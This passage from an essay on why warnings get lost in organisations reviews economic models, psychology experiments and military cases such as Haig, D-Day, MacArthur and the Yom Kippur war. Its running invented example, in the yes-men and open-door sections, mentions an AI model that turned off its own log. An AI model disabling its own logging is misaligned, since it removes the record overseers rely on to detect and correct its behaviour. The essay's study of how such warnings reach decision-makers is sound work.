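Most warnings pass through several people who care about the outcome. *Hierarchical cheap talk* (Ambrus, Azevedo and Kamada, 2013) analyses a chain in which everyone wants to influence the final decision. It shows that when nobody randomises, intermediaries can't improve on direct communication, more biased intermediaries let less information through, and the order of intermediaries makes no difference.

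To see why, suppose a chief of staff stands between the aide and the leader. When the aide reports "high", the chief of staff can pass it on, which produces caution of 0.93, or say "medium", which produces 0.70. Changing the report benefits the chief of staff only if their bias is more than half the gap between these two levels of caution, or about 0.12. A chief of staff with a bias of 0.10, twice the aide's, therefore passes on all three reports unchanged. With a bias of 0.15, three categories no longer work and the leader can learn only whether the risk is above or below 0.6, and with a bias above 0.25 she learns nothing.

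Each person in the chain has to pass this test separately, so the most biased person sets the limit, whatever their position. A company that replaces a moderately biased middle manager gains nothing if the chief of staff is more biased. *Hierarchical Bayesian Persuasion* contains a related result. When a sender has to persuade each person in a hierarchy in turn, one of the best strategies is to aim at the person who is hardest to persuade.

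Random behaviour changes these results. Suppose the aide's bias is 0.3, too large for the leader to believe anything he tells her directly. He instead reports through a cautious chief of staff, who wants the risk to look 0.1 higher than it is. The aide tells the chief of staff whether the risk is above 0.8. The chief of staff always reports "high" if it is, and reports "high" 37.5% of the time if it isn't. The leader responds to "high" with caution of 0.6 and to "low" with 0.4. The aide now has less to gain from lying, because a false "low" might turn into "high" anyway. The leader's average loss falls by only 12%, and 60% of the alarms are false. In their supplementary appendix (2011), Ambrus and colleagues argue that nobody needs to randomise deliberately, because a little uncertainty about how biased the intermediary is has nearly the same effect.

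The appendix also has an example in which two very biased intermediaries receive a report at the same time and pass it on separately, though either would have blocked it as the only intermediary. The example can be reversed to fit aides who want risk to look low. The leader then assumes the worst possible risk whenever the two disagree, so neither wants to be the only one to say "low". But if they agree beforehand to both say "low", both do better and the leader learns nothing. Parallel routes therefore protect her only as long as the people on them don't coordinate.

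Migrow's *Designing Communication Hierarchies to Elicit Information* examines how a manager should arrange employees who each hold some information and have their own biases. The best arrangement for getting honest reports groups people with similar biases and, under simple conditions, has a single intermediary reporting to the manager. Adding more routes to the manager therefore does not always help. The model doesn't cover an intermediary who is ill, overworked or wrong about what matters.

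### Yes-men without flattery

Someone with no interest in the decision may still distort a report if their pay depends on the boss's opinion of their work. Prendergast's *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993) models firms that evaluate employees subjectively. The boss can't observe the truth, so she judges a report partly by how well it fits what she already believes. An employee who has some idea of her view can earn a better evaluation by moving the report towards it.

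Suppose the safety lead already believes that the logging software is unreliable, and the manager knows this. A report of "logging anomalies" will look like competent work, while "the model turned off its own log" may look like a failure to check the software. If the manager reports "logging anomalies", the safety lead counts it as a second opinion, although it partly repeats the safety lead's own belief. This is another way for reports to lose independence, and more of them from the same team would only increase the safety lead's confidence.

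The pressure to conform comes from the firm's attempt to reward effort. Prendergast showed that a firm may therefore do better to give up incentive pay to keep its employees honest. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, showed that a firm can avoid this trade-off with what they call integrity contracts, under which an employee both works hard and reports truthfully. A company that evaluates people informally, without such a contract, still has Prendergast's problem.

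### When an open door makes things worse

*Abuse of Authority and Hierarchical Communication* (Friebel and Raith, 2004) showed how letting staff write to the top, to get around middle managers who block messages, can backfire. A manager who fears that a talented subordinate will take their job can protect themselves by hiring someone less talented.

The 2001 version of their paper gives the full model. Top management appoints a manager, who may be good or bad at the job, and the manager recruits an employee. An employee who turns out to be better than the manager can prove it, and the proof reaches top management with a probability that depends on how open communication is. If it receives the proof, top management promotes the employee and fires the manager. If top management receives no proof, it keeps the manager when results are good and replaces them when results are poor.

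Suppose a bad manager's team gets good results 40% of the time with a strong employee and 20% of the time with a weak one. If no messages reach the top, hiring the strong employee doubles the manager's chance of keeping the job. If 80% of messages get through, the manager's chance with the strong employee falls to 8%, and the weak employee is the safer choice. The two choices are equally safe when half of the messages get through.

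With a completely open door, bad managers may hire only weak employees, who have nothing to report. Top management then hears as little as it would with a closed door, and has a weaker workforce. Friebel and Raith proved that strictly enforcing the chain of command is more profitable than complete openness under three conditions: top management has no control over whom managers hire, openness has no other benefits, and future output counts for no more than present output. Outside those conditions, the best policy may be an open door, a closed one or something in between. The best policy is more open when top management watches hiring closely, and less open when managers earn much more than their subordinates.

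These results apply only partly to safety warnings. In the model, the employee is in effect saying "I should have my manager's job", which someone reporting that an AI model turned off its own log is not doing. Hearing about dangers is one of the other benefits of openness, which favour a direct channel. But a warning sent over a manager's head can still suggest that the manager missed something, and a manager who expects this may prefer to hire testers who find little.

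A company can reduce that temptation without closing the channel by giving someone else the final say over who becomes a tester. It could also rule out promoting anyone directly into their own manager's job, which Friebel and Raith say many organisations already do. They add that this protects managers only partly, because top management can still remove a manager it now believes is incompetent, even if the employee who reported them doesn't get the job.

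## Experiments, surveys and company records on bad news passed upward

Mathematical models of organisations need an assumption about how often people pass warnings on. Psychologists and management researchers have tried to measure this, mostly with students in invented situations and sometimes with surveys or company records. Some studied people who see a problem themselves and say nothing, while others studied managers who stop somebody else's message from going further. A promise not to punish bad news may persuade a frightened engineer to speak, but it won't help much if the engineer's manager has no time to deal with the report.

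### The reluctance to bring bad news

*Media Selection for the Delivery of Good and Bad News* (Head, Griffin and Bateman, 1984) describes an experiment that the psychologists Rosen and Tesser published in 1970. While each of 36 participants worked on a dummy task, an experimenter came in and said that another participant, who was not there, should call home for some good news or, in other sessions, some bad news. The experimenters then left, supposedly to look for the missing person, who was working with the experimenters and soon walked in. All but one of the participants told the newcomer that there was a message. Of those who had heard that the news was good, 82% also said that it was good, but only 26% of those who had heard that it was bad said so, even after the newcomer asked whether they knew anything else about the call.

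Rosen and Tesser called the reluctance to pass on bad news the MUM effect, for keeping "mum about undesirable messages". Nearly all participants delivered the message, but most of those with bad news left out the most important part. They had no promotion to lose and had not caused the bad news, so people can distort a message without the ambition that Tullock and Downs emphasised, although ambition may make the distortion worse.

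In a 1972 follow-up, Tesser, Rosen and Conlee had participants take a phone message meant for one of two people who had just left a waiting room. If the person it was meant for came back first, every participant passed on good news but only half passed on bad news. If the other person came back first, 85% said that the call had come and whether the news was good or bad. People seem fairly willing to share bad news with someone it doesn't affect. An engineer might tell a chief of staff about a problem more readily than they would tell the executive whose product it threatens, which would be a point in favour of gatekeepers.

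People are reluctant to pass on bad news even when they don't have to face the recipient. In *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown*, O'Neal, Levine and Frank (1979) "lost" postcards on public transport in Paris, Madrid, London, Geneva and Frankfurt. People returned more of the cards with good news than with bad news, but only when the message was important, and not in Madrid.

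People may withhold bad news more out of consideration for the recipient than to protect themselves. Dibble (2017), in *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, asked students to imagine that they had accidentally seen a close friend's exam mark and the friend then asked about it. Among the 309 students in the analysis, reluctance to share the mark averaged 5.4 on a seven-point scale if the friend had failed and 2.3 if they had passed. Reluctance rose mainly with fear of distressing the friend, and much less with fear of blame. But nobody could blame these students for the friend's result, whereas an engineer may be reporting a fault in something their own team built.

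People with a duty to deliver bad news may behave differently. Head and colleagues gave 35 students the role of a middle manager who had to tell supervisors whether the company had approved their budget requests. The managers delivered bad news in person more often than by memo or telephone, although the researchers had expected them to choose less personal means when the answer was no. However, this news travelled down the hierarchy, and the instructions required the managers to pass it on, so the experiment could not show whether they would otherwise have withheld it.

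### When the person who sees the problem says nothing

Large software projects are useful for studying silence about problems because they usually fail slowly and after many warning signs, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting*. *Positive Psychology in Information Technology Project Management* cites a 2007 study by Snow and colleagues, who found that more than 60% of the status reports they examined were biased, generally toward optimism.

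In *Keeping Mum as the Project Goes Under*, Smith, Keil and Depledge (2001) ran an experiment on what makes people reluctant to report a failing project. They varied how much damage the failure would do if the participant kept quiet, and how much wrongdoing the participant had observed. Their model explained a significant part of the variation in reluctance, and the results suggested people approach reporting inside the organisation somewhat differently from reporting outside it.

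Petter, Randolph and colleagues (2016), in *The Trouble with Troubled Projects*, repeated the experiment almost exactly and got mixed results. As in the original, participants who thought that somebody should report the bad news felt more responsible for reporting it, though only to people inside the organisation. Those who felt more responsible were more reluctant to report to someone in their chain of command, whereas in the original they were less reluctant. Participants who saw a greater risk were not reliably more likely to think that somebody should report it, and observed wrongdoing had no significant effect on how responsible they felt. Petter and colleagues suggest that company scandals, and the laws that followed them, may have changed how people respond. Because the two experiments found opposite effects of responsibility on reluctance, a company can't assume that staff with a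 strong sense of duty will take bad news to their own manager.

Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 employees, most of whom had at some point kept a concern from a superior. The reason they gave most often was fear that others would see them negatively. In *Corporate hierarchy and vertical information flow inside the firm*, Reitzig and Maciejovsky (2015) note that employees mentioned hierarchy as a reason for silence in 20% of that study's cases, but that the data can't separate hierarchy from other explanations.

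In 2011, Detert and Edmondson studied the unspoken rules behind such silence. For example, employees took it for granted that they should not speak up without solid data or a solution, embarrass the boss in public, or go over the boss's head. Because people rarely test these rules, a leader who would welcome an early and uncertain warning may never get one. The engineer in the invented company had already broken the rule about solid data by reporting four test runs that nobody could explain.

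Ambition and insecurity also seem to affect upward reporting. Barndt's review *Upward communication filtering in the project management environment* (1981) includes a 1973 study by Athanassiades of two occupational groups. People who were keener to rise, or who felt less secure, distorted more of what they told their superiors, and people with more autonomy distorted less. In 1978, O'Reilly found only weak support for the link with ambition. Trust in the superior was more strongly and consistently associated with open communication, although O'Reilly found that even people who trusted their superiors were biased against passing on unfavourable information.

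In *Can we talk?*, Scrimpshire, Lensges and colleagues (2021) surveyed employees of a large healthcare organisation over three weeks. Employees who felt empowered by a good relationship with their manager were less likely to withhold bad news or blur its details. The link was stronger where there was less preoccupation with the bottom line. Such surveys can't easily show whether trust makes employees candid or candour leads managers to trust them.

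### How much gets through a single step

Barndt also collected laboratory figures on how much information people pass one step up a hierarchy. In a 1974 study by O'Reilly and Roberts, people playing managers in a personnel department passed on 73% of the available information and 72% of the items that independent judges had marked as important, so they did not favour the important items. In two 1977 experiments by Boyles and Wicker, set in research and development projects, participants passed on 54% and 65% of all information, but 63% and 77% of the important items. If three people in a row each independently passed on 72% of the important items, 37% would reach the top.

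Reitzig and Maciejovsky used a rarer source, a company's record of what middle managers did with other people's messages. They tested whether middle managers pass on more when more superiors will recheck the decision, as Sah and Stiglitz's theory implies. In that theory, a manager can risk sending up a doubtful proposal because somebody above will probably catch it if it is bad. Organisational psychologists instead expect managers with more superiors to pass on less, because they fear criticism more and feel they have less control over what happens.

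The company made consumer goods, had its headquarters in Europe and employed about 50,000 people. From 2006 to May 2008 it ran a campaign for new ideas, which any employee could submit online, usually in about 50 words. A middle manager then decided whether the idea was useful locally, useful to the wider business, both or neither. Ideas for the wider business went to senior managers, who judged them again. The middle manager and local colleagues handled local ideas. If the manager thought an idea was irrelevant, it went no further and nobody rechecked it. Managers approved about half of the ideas and sent roughly a third of all ideas to senior managers. Employees could not see who had evaluated their ideas, so the managers had little reason to worry that employees would resent them.

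The company supplied 22,958 valid ideas. Reitzig and Maciejovsky analysed 9,765 of them, after leaving out those not in English or German, those that no one had evaluated and those with incomplete records. To measure hierarchy, they counted the units at each level of a division, multiplied each count by the level's rank, and added the results. A division with two units on its upper level and eight on its lower level scores 2 × 2 + 8 × 1 = 12. The score therefore rises with the number of levels and the number of units near the top.

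They then estimated how readily each manager passed ideas up, adjusting for the topic, length and wording of the ideas and for similarities between the manager and the employee. They compared these estimates for 110 managers, adjusting for the size of the division and some of the managers' characteristics. Managers in steeper hierarchies passed fewer ideas up. They estimated that adding one manager at a division's second-highest level would reduce the number of ideas coming up from below by roughly 10%.

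Hierarchy had no visible effect when the same managers judged whether ideas were useful locally, a decision that no superior would recheck, so managers in steeper divisions were not simply harsher on all ideas. But hierarchy was scored for whole divisions, and the company had only three main ones, so the finding depends on a comparison of three divisions, however many ideas they handled. Anything else that discouraged one division's managers from involving their superiors could have produced it. The measures of quality were also crude, so the results don't show whether the lost ideas were any good.

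Managers were also about eight percentage points more likely to send up an idea if its author worked in their own division at the same site. Olav Sorenson, who studied the same campaign with Reitzig, calls these middle managers "the gatekeepers" in Yale Alumni Magazine's *Innovation and the enemy within*. If they treat warnings the same way, they would be less likely to pass on a report from an outside tester than one from a nearby colleague.

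### Fear of criticism or too much trouble

To find out why managers might hold ideas back, Reitzig and Maciejovsky ran an experiment with 60 students. In each round, a student saw ten ideas, five of them good, and had enough money to learn the exact quality of six. The student then chose which ideas to pass upward, sometimes to a single superior and sometimes to the first of two. A computer played the superiors. The student earned less whenever the organisation rejected a good idea or adopted a bad one.

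After 20 rounds, one group continued under the same rules. Students in a second group lost 400 units of pay if they passed a bad idea upward, to imitate the fear of criticism. Students in a third group paid 200 units for every idea they passed upward, good or bad. This charge represented what the researchers call lack of control, through the time a manager spends answering superiors' questions about each idea.

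Adding a second superior made no reliable difference under the original rules. Relative to that result, it reduced the number of ideas passed up per round by about 0.2 in the group that feared criticism, which was only weakly significant statistically, and by about 2.2 in the group that paid for every idea. Reitzig and Maciejovsky concluded that lack of control was a far stronger motive for withholding ideas than fear of criticism.

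That conclusion depends on the amounts Reitzig and Maciejovsky chose. A student who passed five ideas upward, one of them bad, would lose 1,000 units under the charge for every idea but 400 under the penalty for bad ones. They also set both amounts so that students would earn more by passing fewer ideas upward when there were two superiors. The experiment shows that people respond to such charges, but not how strong similar deterrents are in a real company, which Reitzig and Maciejovsky acknowledge is an open question. The result is still a reminder that a manager can hold things back without being afraid. For example, a safety lead who expects every report to bring three meetings and a request for more data may stop sending the doubtful ones.

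### Bad news does not travel like ideas

In *Types of Upward Communication and Organizational Characteristics in Japanese Firms*, Kato, Numagami and colleagues (2013) compared the flow of ideas with the flow of bad news in 137 business units of 21 firms. In early 2009 they collected 874 responses, with at least six middle managers answering each question in every unit. On average, respondents estimated that 51% of their information about the unit's strategic direction reached the general manager, and that the general manager knew 73% of the bad news he or she should know.

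More strategic information reached the general manager in units where there were fewer levels, middle managers helped set their own goals, or the general manager was willing to listen. None of these factors was significantly associated with the flow of bad news once the researchers controlled for the others they measured. More bad news got through where middle managers relied more on a formal plan and where the general manager had more influence with top management, other departments and customers. Kato and colleagues suggest that a "soft" style encourages ideas but may do little for bad news, which may require discipline and a powerful boss. A plan might also help by giving people a target, so that they can tell when they have missed it.

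Middle managers who knew a larger number of senior people reported that less of both kinds of information got through. This is weak evidence against informal routes to the top, because the researchers did not control for the size of the unit. They counted the senior people whom a manager knew by name and face, and that number is likely to be higher in larger units.

The middle managers surveyed were also guessing what their boss knew, and could not count bad news that had never reached them. Nor can the survey show that a formal plan or an influential boss caused more bad news to get through. But it is a good reason not to apply Reitzig and Maciejovsky's 10% to safety warnings, because both studies found that fewer ideas get through in steeper hierarchies, while Kato and colleagues found no such pattern for bad news.

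None of these studies included an aide who controls access to a leader. The managers in the ideas campaign came closest, because they received other people's messages and could reject them without anyone checking. Ideas also waited about 78 days on average for an evaluation, a delay that could be disastrous for a warning. But the researchers analysed only the managers' yes-or-no decisions, and had no data on how managers described ideas in conversation or which employees tried and failed to get a meeting with a senior manager. Pettigrew's account of Jim Kenny, who told a board about its computers, comes closer to the work of a chief of staff, but it is a single case.

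### The deaf effect

A warning that gets past every gatekeeper can still fail if the person who receives it carries on regardless. Keil and Robey named this the "deaf effect" in 1999. They had interviewed auditors whose warnings about troubled software projects had been ignored, and some of those auditors had lost their jobs.

The launch of HealthCare.gov, the American government's health insurance website, may be an example. According to MIT Sloan Management Review, outside consultants gave a clear warning in late March 2013, and some senior White House officials were briefed on it in April. The site opened on 1 October and quickly ran into serious trouble. Some lawmakers said that Congress had heard as late as September that the project was on track. On these accounts, the warning reached the White House but not Congress, which was also responsible for oversight.

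Researchers have mostly studied the deaf effect by asking people to play a manager who receives a warning. In Cuellar, Keil and Johnson's *The Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting in Information Systems Projects* (2006), participants were willing to pull back from a project when they thought the warning was relevant. Their judgment of its relevance depended on the credibility and gender of the person who brought it.

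In two experiments, Nuijten, Keil and Commandeur (2016), in *Collaborative Partner or Opponent*, found that people who saw the person warning them as a partner rather than an opponent took the warning more seriously, perceived more risk and were less willing to continue the project. The difference was smaller when the researchers described the outcomes as losses, and larger when participants felt they had a lot of control over the project.

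*Does the Organization Power through Top Management Support help Internal Auditors* describes an experiment on whether visible support from top management helps an unpopular auditor. The participants were 93 accounting students in Belgium with an average of three months' work experience. They played the owner of a software project at an insurance company and read that an internal auditor had found serious problems and recommended a change of course. Support from top management made no significant difference overall. It helped when the students saw the auditor as an opponent, and may have backfired when they saw the auditor as a partner. Only 78 answers were usable, about 20 for each version of the story, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

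Evidence from real organisations comes largely from the people who gave the warnings. *Partners or opponents* examined ten cases through interviews with auditors. A manager in one of these cases might say that the auditor had been wrong, or had raised the same alarm about every project. Without a count of false warnings, it is hard to tell whether a manager ignored sound warnings or had good reason to dismiss them.

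Managers may also have too little freedom to act on what they hear. In Maryland Smith's *Why Your Boss Can't Hear You* (2019), Tangirala, Venkataramani and Sherf argue that managers often fail to encourage people to speak up because their organisations put them in "impossible positions", not because they care only about their own ideas.

When staff do not report problems, senior managers can be harder to convince that the problems exist. In *Critical upward communication*, Tourish describes presenting staff survey results to senior managers. They generally accepted good findings without question and often said they had known them already. Bad findings frequently shocked them, although middle managers and other employees were rarely surprised. Some senior managers went to work on the problems, but others insisted the data must be flawed, because no one had ever raised such issues with them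 before.

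## Military case histories of staffs that held back warnings

In wartime headquarters a few aides controlled much of what reached the commander, and historians can compare the surviving diaries, orders and intelligence summaries with what the commander did next. Four cases come up often: the British headquarters in France in 1917, the German high command on D-Day, General MacArthur's headquarters during the Korean War, and Israeli military intelligence in 1973. The Israeli case fits the popular account of all four much better than the others do. In that account, an aide kept the truth from a leader who would otherwise have acted on it.

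### Haig and Charteris, 1917

Field Marshal Sir Douglas Haig commanded the British army on the Western Front, and Brigadier-General John Charteris ran intelligence at his headquarters. George Macdonogh, the intelligence chief at the War Office in London, was less hopeful than Charteris about how soon Germany would run out of soldiers.

In June 1917 Haig wanted ministers to approve an offensive in Flanders. Drawing on the work of his intelligence chief, John Charteris, he told them that Germany was within six months of exhausting its manpower if fighting continued at the same intensity. Sir William Robertson, the head of the army in London, knew that the War Office's figures differed and wrote to Haig that it would be regrettable if ministers saw two conflicting estimates. Robertson was therefore a gatekeeper too, because he stood between both sets of figures and the ministers. The offensive,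 usually known as Passchendaele, lasted from 31 July to November. The British suffered roughly a quarter of a million casualties and did not break the German army.

The best evidence that Charteris suppressed a report concerns the weeks before the British tank attack at Cambrai on 20 November. James Marshall-Cornwall, who worked under him, recalled decades later that he had found signs of fresh German divisions arriving from the Russian front. Charteris called this a German bluff and kept it from Haig, saying it might shake the commander's confidence. At least one of the divisions really was arriving. The British gained several miles on the first day, but ten days later a German counter-attack retook most of the ground.

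Politicians blamed Charteris. Haig replied that he himself was responsible for the judgements he had put to the War Cabinet. In December Lord Derby, the war minister, told Haig he could not let loyalty to a subordinate endanger his own position, and Charteris soon lost his post.

Historians still argue about whether Haig or Charteris misled the other. *Haig's Intelligence* (Beach, 2013) reconstructs what the British knew about the German army, and when, to explain why they thought they were winning. Haig's treatment of Macdonogh makes it hard to argue that Charteris deceived him, because Haig knew about the gloomier view from London. In October he wrote in his diary that Macdonogh, a Roman Catholic, might be influenced by tainted Catholic sources. Having dismissed the view because of Macdonogh's religion, Haig would probably have found a reason to dismiss it from Charteris too. Charteris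 did block the warning about Cambrai, but Haig heard the one about German manpower and rejected it.

Even so, the blocked report would probably not have changed much. Haig had a plan ready that depended on surprise, though news of one or more extra divisions might have led him to keep a larger reserve or stop the attack sooner. The corps commander on the southern flank separately warned his superiors of the counter-attack, but they did little. Within three months all three corps commanders in the battle had lost their posts, including the one who gave the warning.

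### Hitler's armoured reserve, 6 June 1944

On the evening of 5 June 1944, German intelligence officers in northern France heard the BBC broadcast a line of verse they knew to be a signal to the French resistance that the invasion was close. The Fifteenth Army, near Calais, went on alert, but the senior headquarters in France did not alert the Seventh Army, which held Normandy.

Before dawn on 6 June 1944, Field Marshal Gerd von Rundstedt, the German commander in the west, knew that Allied paratroopers had landed in Normandy. He ordered two strong armoured divisions towards the coast, but they were in a reserve that could not move without Hitler's permission. General Alfred Jodl, chief of operations at the high command, stopped them until Hitler could decide. Hitler had gone to bed late and was asleep at his house in the Bavarian Alps. He released the divisions in the afternoon, about ten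 hours after Rundstedt's order.

The staff therefore delayed a request for a decision, and nobody needed to soften its wording. In the popular version, no one dared to wake Hitler. Cornelius Ryan, whose book *The Longest Day* (1959) helped to spread the story, added that Rundstedt had the right to telephone Hitler directly but would not plead with a man he despised.

Hitler's sleep explains only part of the delay. Accounts differ on when he woke, but he was usually up by late morning, and the tanks were still not released for several more hours. Both he and Jodl suspected that Normandy was a diversion from a bigger landing near Calais, as Allied deception had encouraged them to think. Jodl probably gave Rundstedt the same answer Hitler would have given if woken. Hitler had also made himself part of the chain of command for the tanks. When his generals disagreed about whether to keep them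 near the beaches or further inland, he split up the force and kept part of it under his own control, so its release needed his approval.

Releasing the two reserve divisions earlier could have helped the Germans around Caen. The nearer one went into action there on 7 June, and with ten more hours it might have attacked while the British and Canadians were still getting established. The other was much further away. A third armoured division, the 21st Panzer, was already close to Caen and did not need Hitler's permission, but it did not attack towards the coast until late afternoon on 6 June, partly because its commanders first sent it against the paratroopers and then changed their minds. The reserve divisions would have faced similar confusion, as well as Allied aircraft and naval guns. They might have retaken ground and killed more Allied troops, but they are unlikely to have defeated all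 five landings.

### MacArthur and Willoughby, late 1950

General Douglas MacArthur commanded the United Nations forces in Korea from Tokyo. His intelligence chief, Major General Charles Willoughby, had served him since the Second World War. MacArthur kept the CIA at a distance from his command, so he depended heavily on Willoughby for intelligence.

In early October 1950, China warned through the Indian ambassador in Beijing that it would intervene if American troops entered North Korea. American troops went in, and Chinese troops began crossing the Yalu, the border river, on 19 October. Within days, South Korean units had captured Chinese soldiers. At the start of November, a Chinese force inflicted heavy losses on an American cavalry regiment at Unsan and then withdrew into the hills.

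Willoughby at first doubted that the prisoners came from complete Chinese units. Later he accepted that China had sent troops, but he kept his estimate of their number low. When MacArthur began an offensive on 24 November that he hoped would end the war, the estimate was no higher than about 70,000, while the real number was around 300,000. The Chinese attacked the next day, drove the UN forces out of North Korea and took Seoul in early January.

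In *The Coldest Winter* (2007), the journalist David Halberstam blamed Willoughby for shaping intelligence to suit MacArthur. He drew on John Chiles, an operations officer in Korea, who accused Willoughby of falsifying reports and producing whatever intelligence MacArthur wanted.

Some of the records support Willoughby. He reported in his daily summaries that large Chinese armies were gathering in Manchuria, and he held that it was Washington's job to predict whether China would use them. The CIA did no better, judging on 12 October that full-scale intervention was unlikely that year.

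MacArthur's own messages also show that he knew about the danger. On 6 November, angry that Washington had stopped him from bombing the Yalu bridges, he told the Joint Chiefs of Staff that troops and supplies were pouring across and that this "threatens the ultimate destruction of the forces under my command". Less than three weeks later he attacked anyway, believing that air power could keep most Chinese reinforcements out. Willoughby's low figures made that decision easier to defend.

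An honest report would have given a wide range for the number of Chinese troops, with a frightening upper end, instead of the figure of 300,000. Chinese troops marched at night and hid during the day, and no one on the UN side had an accurate count. Washington might have made more use of such a range than MacArthur would have. The Joint Chiefs were already uneasy about the gap between the two halves of his army, but they were reluctant to overrule a general who had just won a spectacular victory at Inchon. The range might have given them grounds to order a halt further south, at the narrow part of the peninsula, as the British had suggested. China would probably have attacked there too, but the UN forces would have been closer together and less exposed.

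### Zeira and the silent devices, 1973

By the start of October 1973, Egypt and Syria had massed troops on Israel's front lines, and Egypt said it was holding an exercise. Major General Eli Zeira, the head of Israeli military intelligence, thought war unlikely. He relied on an assumption, which Israelis called "the Concept", that Egypt would not attack until it had aircraft and missiles that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt.

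Warnings stopped at more than one level. Binyamin Siman-Tov, a lieutenant in the intelligence branch of Israel's Southern Command, wrote on 1 and 3 October that the Egyptian exercise might be a cover for war. His superior, David Gedalia, did not pass the reports on to Zeira's headquarters. Most of the intelligence had to go through Zeira to reach the people who could mobilise the reserves: chief of staff David Elazar, defence minister Moshe Dayan and prime minister Golda Meir.

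Zeira also controlled secret listening devices that Israel had planted on Egyptian military communications to warn of an attack. He turned down his officers' requests to put them into regular use, partly because he feared that Egypt would discover them. When his superiors asked about the devices, he left them wrongly believing that the devices were working and had picked up nothing alarming.

An example with invented numbers shows why this did more harm than saying nothing. Suppose Elazar thought there was a 20% chance of war, and that working devices would detect preparations for a real attack 80% of the time and never give a false alarm. If the devices were on and silent, he should have lowered his estimate to about 5%. If they were off, he had learned nothing and should have stayed at 20%. Any leader who believes an unused detector is on and silent will underestimate the risk in the same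 way.

In the early hours of 6 October, the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, reported a warning from a well-placed Egyptian source that war would begin that day. Meir approved a large mobilisation that morning, and Egypt and Syria attacked at 2 p.m. More than 2,500 Israeli soldiers died in the war.

The government set up a commission of inquiry under Shimon Agranat, the president of the Supreme Court. In its first report, in April 1974, the commission gave three main reasons for the intelligence failure. Military intelligence had clung to the Concept. Zeira had promised the army, without a sound basis, enough notice to call up the reserves. And in the last days before the war, his officers had misread many warning signs. The commission recommended that Zeira, three other intelligence officers and Elazar leave their posts. It also objected that ministers depended on military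 intelligence alone for their assessments. The commissioners heard evidence about the listening devices in secret, and Israel released much of the testimony only decades later.

The commission did not recommend that Meir or Dayan resign, and many Israelis thought it had been too easy on them. King Hussein of Jordan had warned Meir in person in late September, and Dayan saw some raw intelligence as well as Zeira's conclusions. Both found the Concept plausible, and Zeira had earned some trust in May, when he played down the risk of war and no attack came, though Elazar had mobilised some forces as a precaution. Zeira has denied misleading his superiors. The political scientist Uri Bar-Joseph argued in *The Watchman Fell Asleep* (2005) that Zeira misled them deliberately, and attributed much of the failure to Zeira's personality.

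Of the four aides, Zeira probably made the most difference. Ministers who believed the Concept might have ignored another pessimistic memo, but they had asked about a specific source of evidence and could not check the answer. With a truthful answer, Elazar could have insisted that Zeira turn the devices on, or asked for the reserves sooner. Even one extra day would have put more tanks on the Golan Heights before the Syrians broke through. It is less certain that Elazar would have got that day, because the devices might have picked up nothing useful and Meir also worried that the United States would blame Israel for starting a war.

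### The problem with learning from famous failures

All four cases are famous because something went badly wrong, so they are a poor guide to how often staffs cause disasters. Suppose a historian finds that aides softened bad news before 16 of 20 defeats. If aides also did so before 16 of 20 victories, the finding would be no evidence that softening bad news causes defeat. This comparison is hard to make because governments rarely appoint commissions to study victories.

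In September 1950, two months before the Chinese offensive, MacArthur landed troops at Inchon, far behind the North Korean lines, although several senior officers thought it too risky. *Command Concepts*, a RAND study (Builder, Bankes and Nordin, 1999), treats Inchon as a near-ideal case of a sound plan that the commander expressed fully and his communications supported well. MacArthur and the same intelligence chief then failed on the Yalu. Studying only one of these cases could be misleading, because Inchon might suggest that a confident commander should ignore doubters and the Yalu might suggest the reverse.

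Builder and colleagues argue that a commander must at least hear information that "disturbs or refutes" the plan, however much he would prefer to hear that it is working. By this standard, Charteris failed at Cambrai whether or not the extra German troops affected the result. The researchers also discuss Field Marshal Montgomery's attempt to seize bridges in the Netherlands in September 1944, when correct intelligence was available but went unheeded. But they chose their six battles to illustrate a theory, so the set cannot show how often warnings fail, even though it includes victories.

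The political scientist Tyler Jost made a similar point in *CCP Wartime Decisionmaking*, a ChinaTalk interview about his research. A leader can be wrong about nearly everything and still succeed. A bet with a 5% chance of success is a bad bet even if it pays off, and a leader who keeps making it will eventually lose. Jost therefore recommends looking at patterns over time before examining single decisions. He also suggested that leaders who rose through a series of gambles may take their success as proof that their instincts are good. MacArthur may have done this after Inchon.

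### Jost's data on leaders and their bureaucracies

Jost, in *Bureaucracies at War* (2024), tried to explain why states so often start crises that gain them nothing. By his count, states have fallen short of their goals in more than half of the international crises they have initiated since the Second World War. He looked for the cause in the rules that govern how diplomats, soldiers and intelligence officers advise a leader. In his theory, the most important features of those rules are how easily officials can get information to the leader and whether agencies can see and challenge one another's information.

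Combining the two features gives four types of institution. Jost says little about the rare type he calls dictatorial. The table describes the other three.

| Type | How information moves | Typical error | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated | Agencies advise the leader together and check each other's claims | Fewest errors, though still some | India in its 2001–2002 crisis with Pakistan |
| Siloed | Each agency reports to the leader but cannot check the others | The leader acts on poor information that nobody has challenged | Pakistan before the 1999 Kargil War |
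| Fragmented | The leader decides largely without the agencies | Useful information exists but does not reach the leader | China before its 1969 border conflict with the Soviet Union |

To test the theory, Jost built a dataset of these institutions in 152 countries from 1946 to 2015. An earlier version, which ended in 2012, included 857 decision-making and coordination bodies. He counted a state as miscalculating if it started a crisis and then failed to achieve its core strategic objectives. States with integrated institutions were significantly less likely to miscalculate than states with siloed or fragmented ones. The political scientist Mastro (2025) reviewed the book in *Uncertainty and Miscalculation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making* and considers its most important statistical contribution to be the finding that institutional design predicts crisis decisions better than whether a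 country is a democracy.

This counts against the view that advisers mostly get in a wise leader's way, but it also suggests that adding more advisers is not enough. A siloed leader may hear from every agency and still be misled, because no one else who knows the subject has had a chance to dispute each agency's report. Zeira's agency was in a similar position in 1973, since no other government agency regularly assessed the risk of war.

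### Mao with and without his advisers

Jost followed the statistics with case studies of China, India, Pakistan and the United States, comparing crises that each country faced under different institutions. One of the sharpest contrasts is in Mao Zedong's China.

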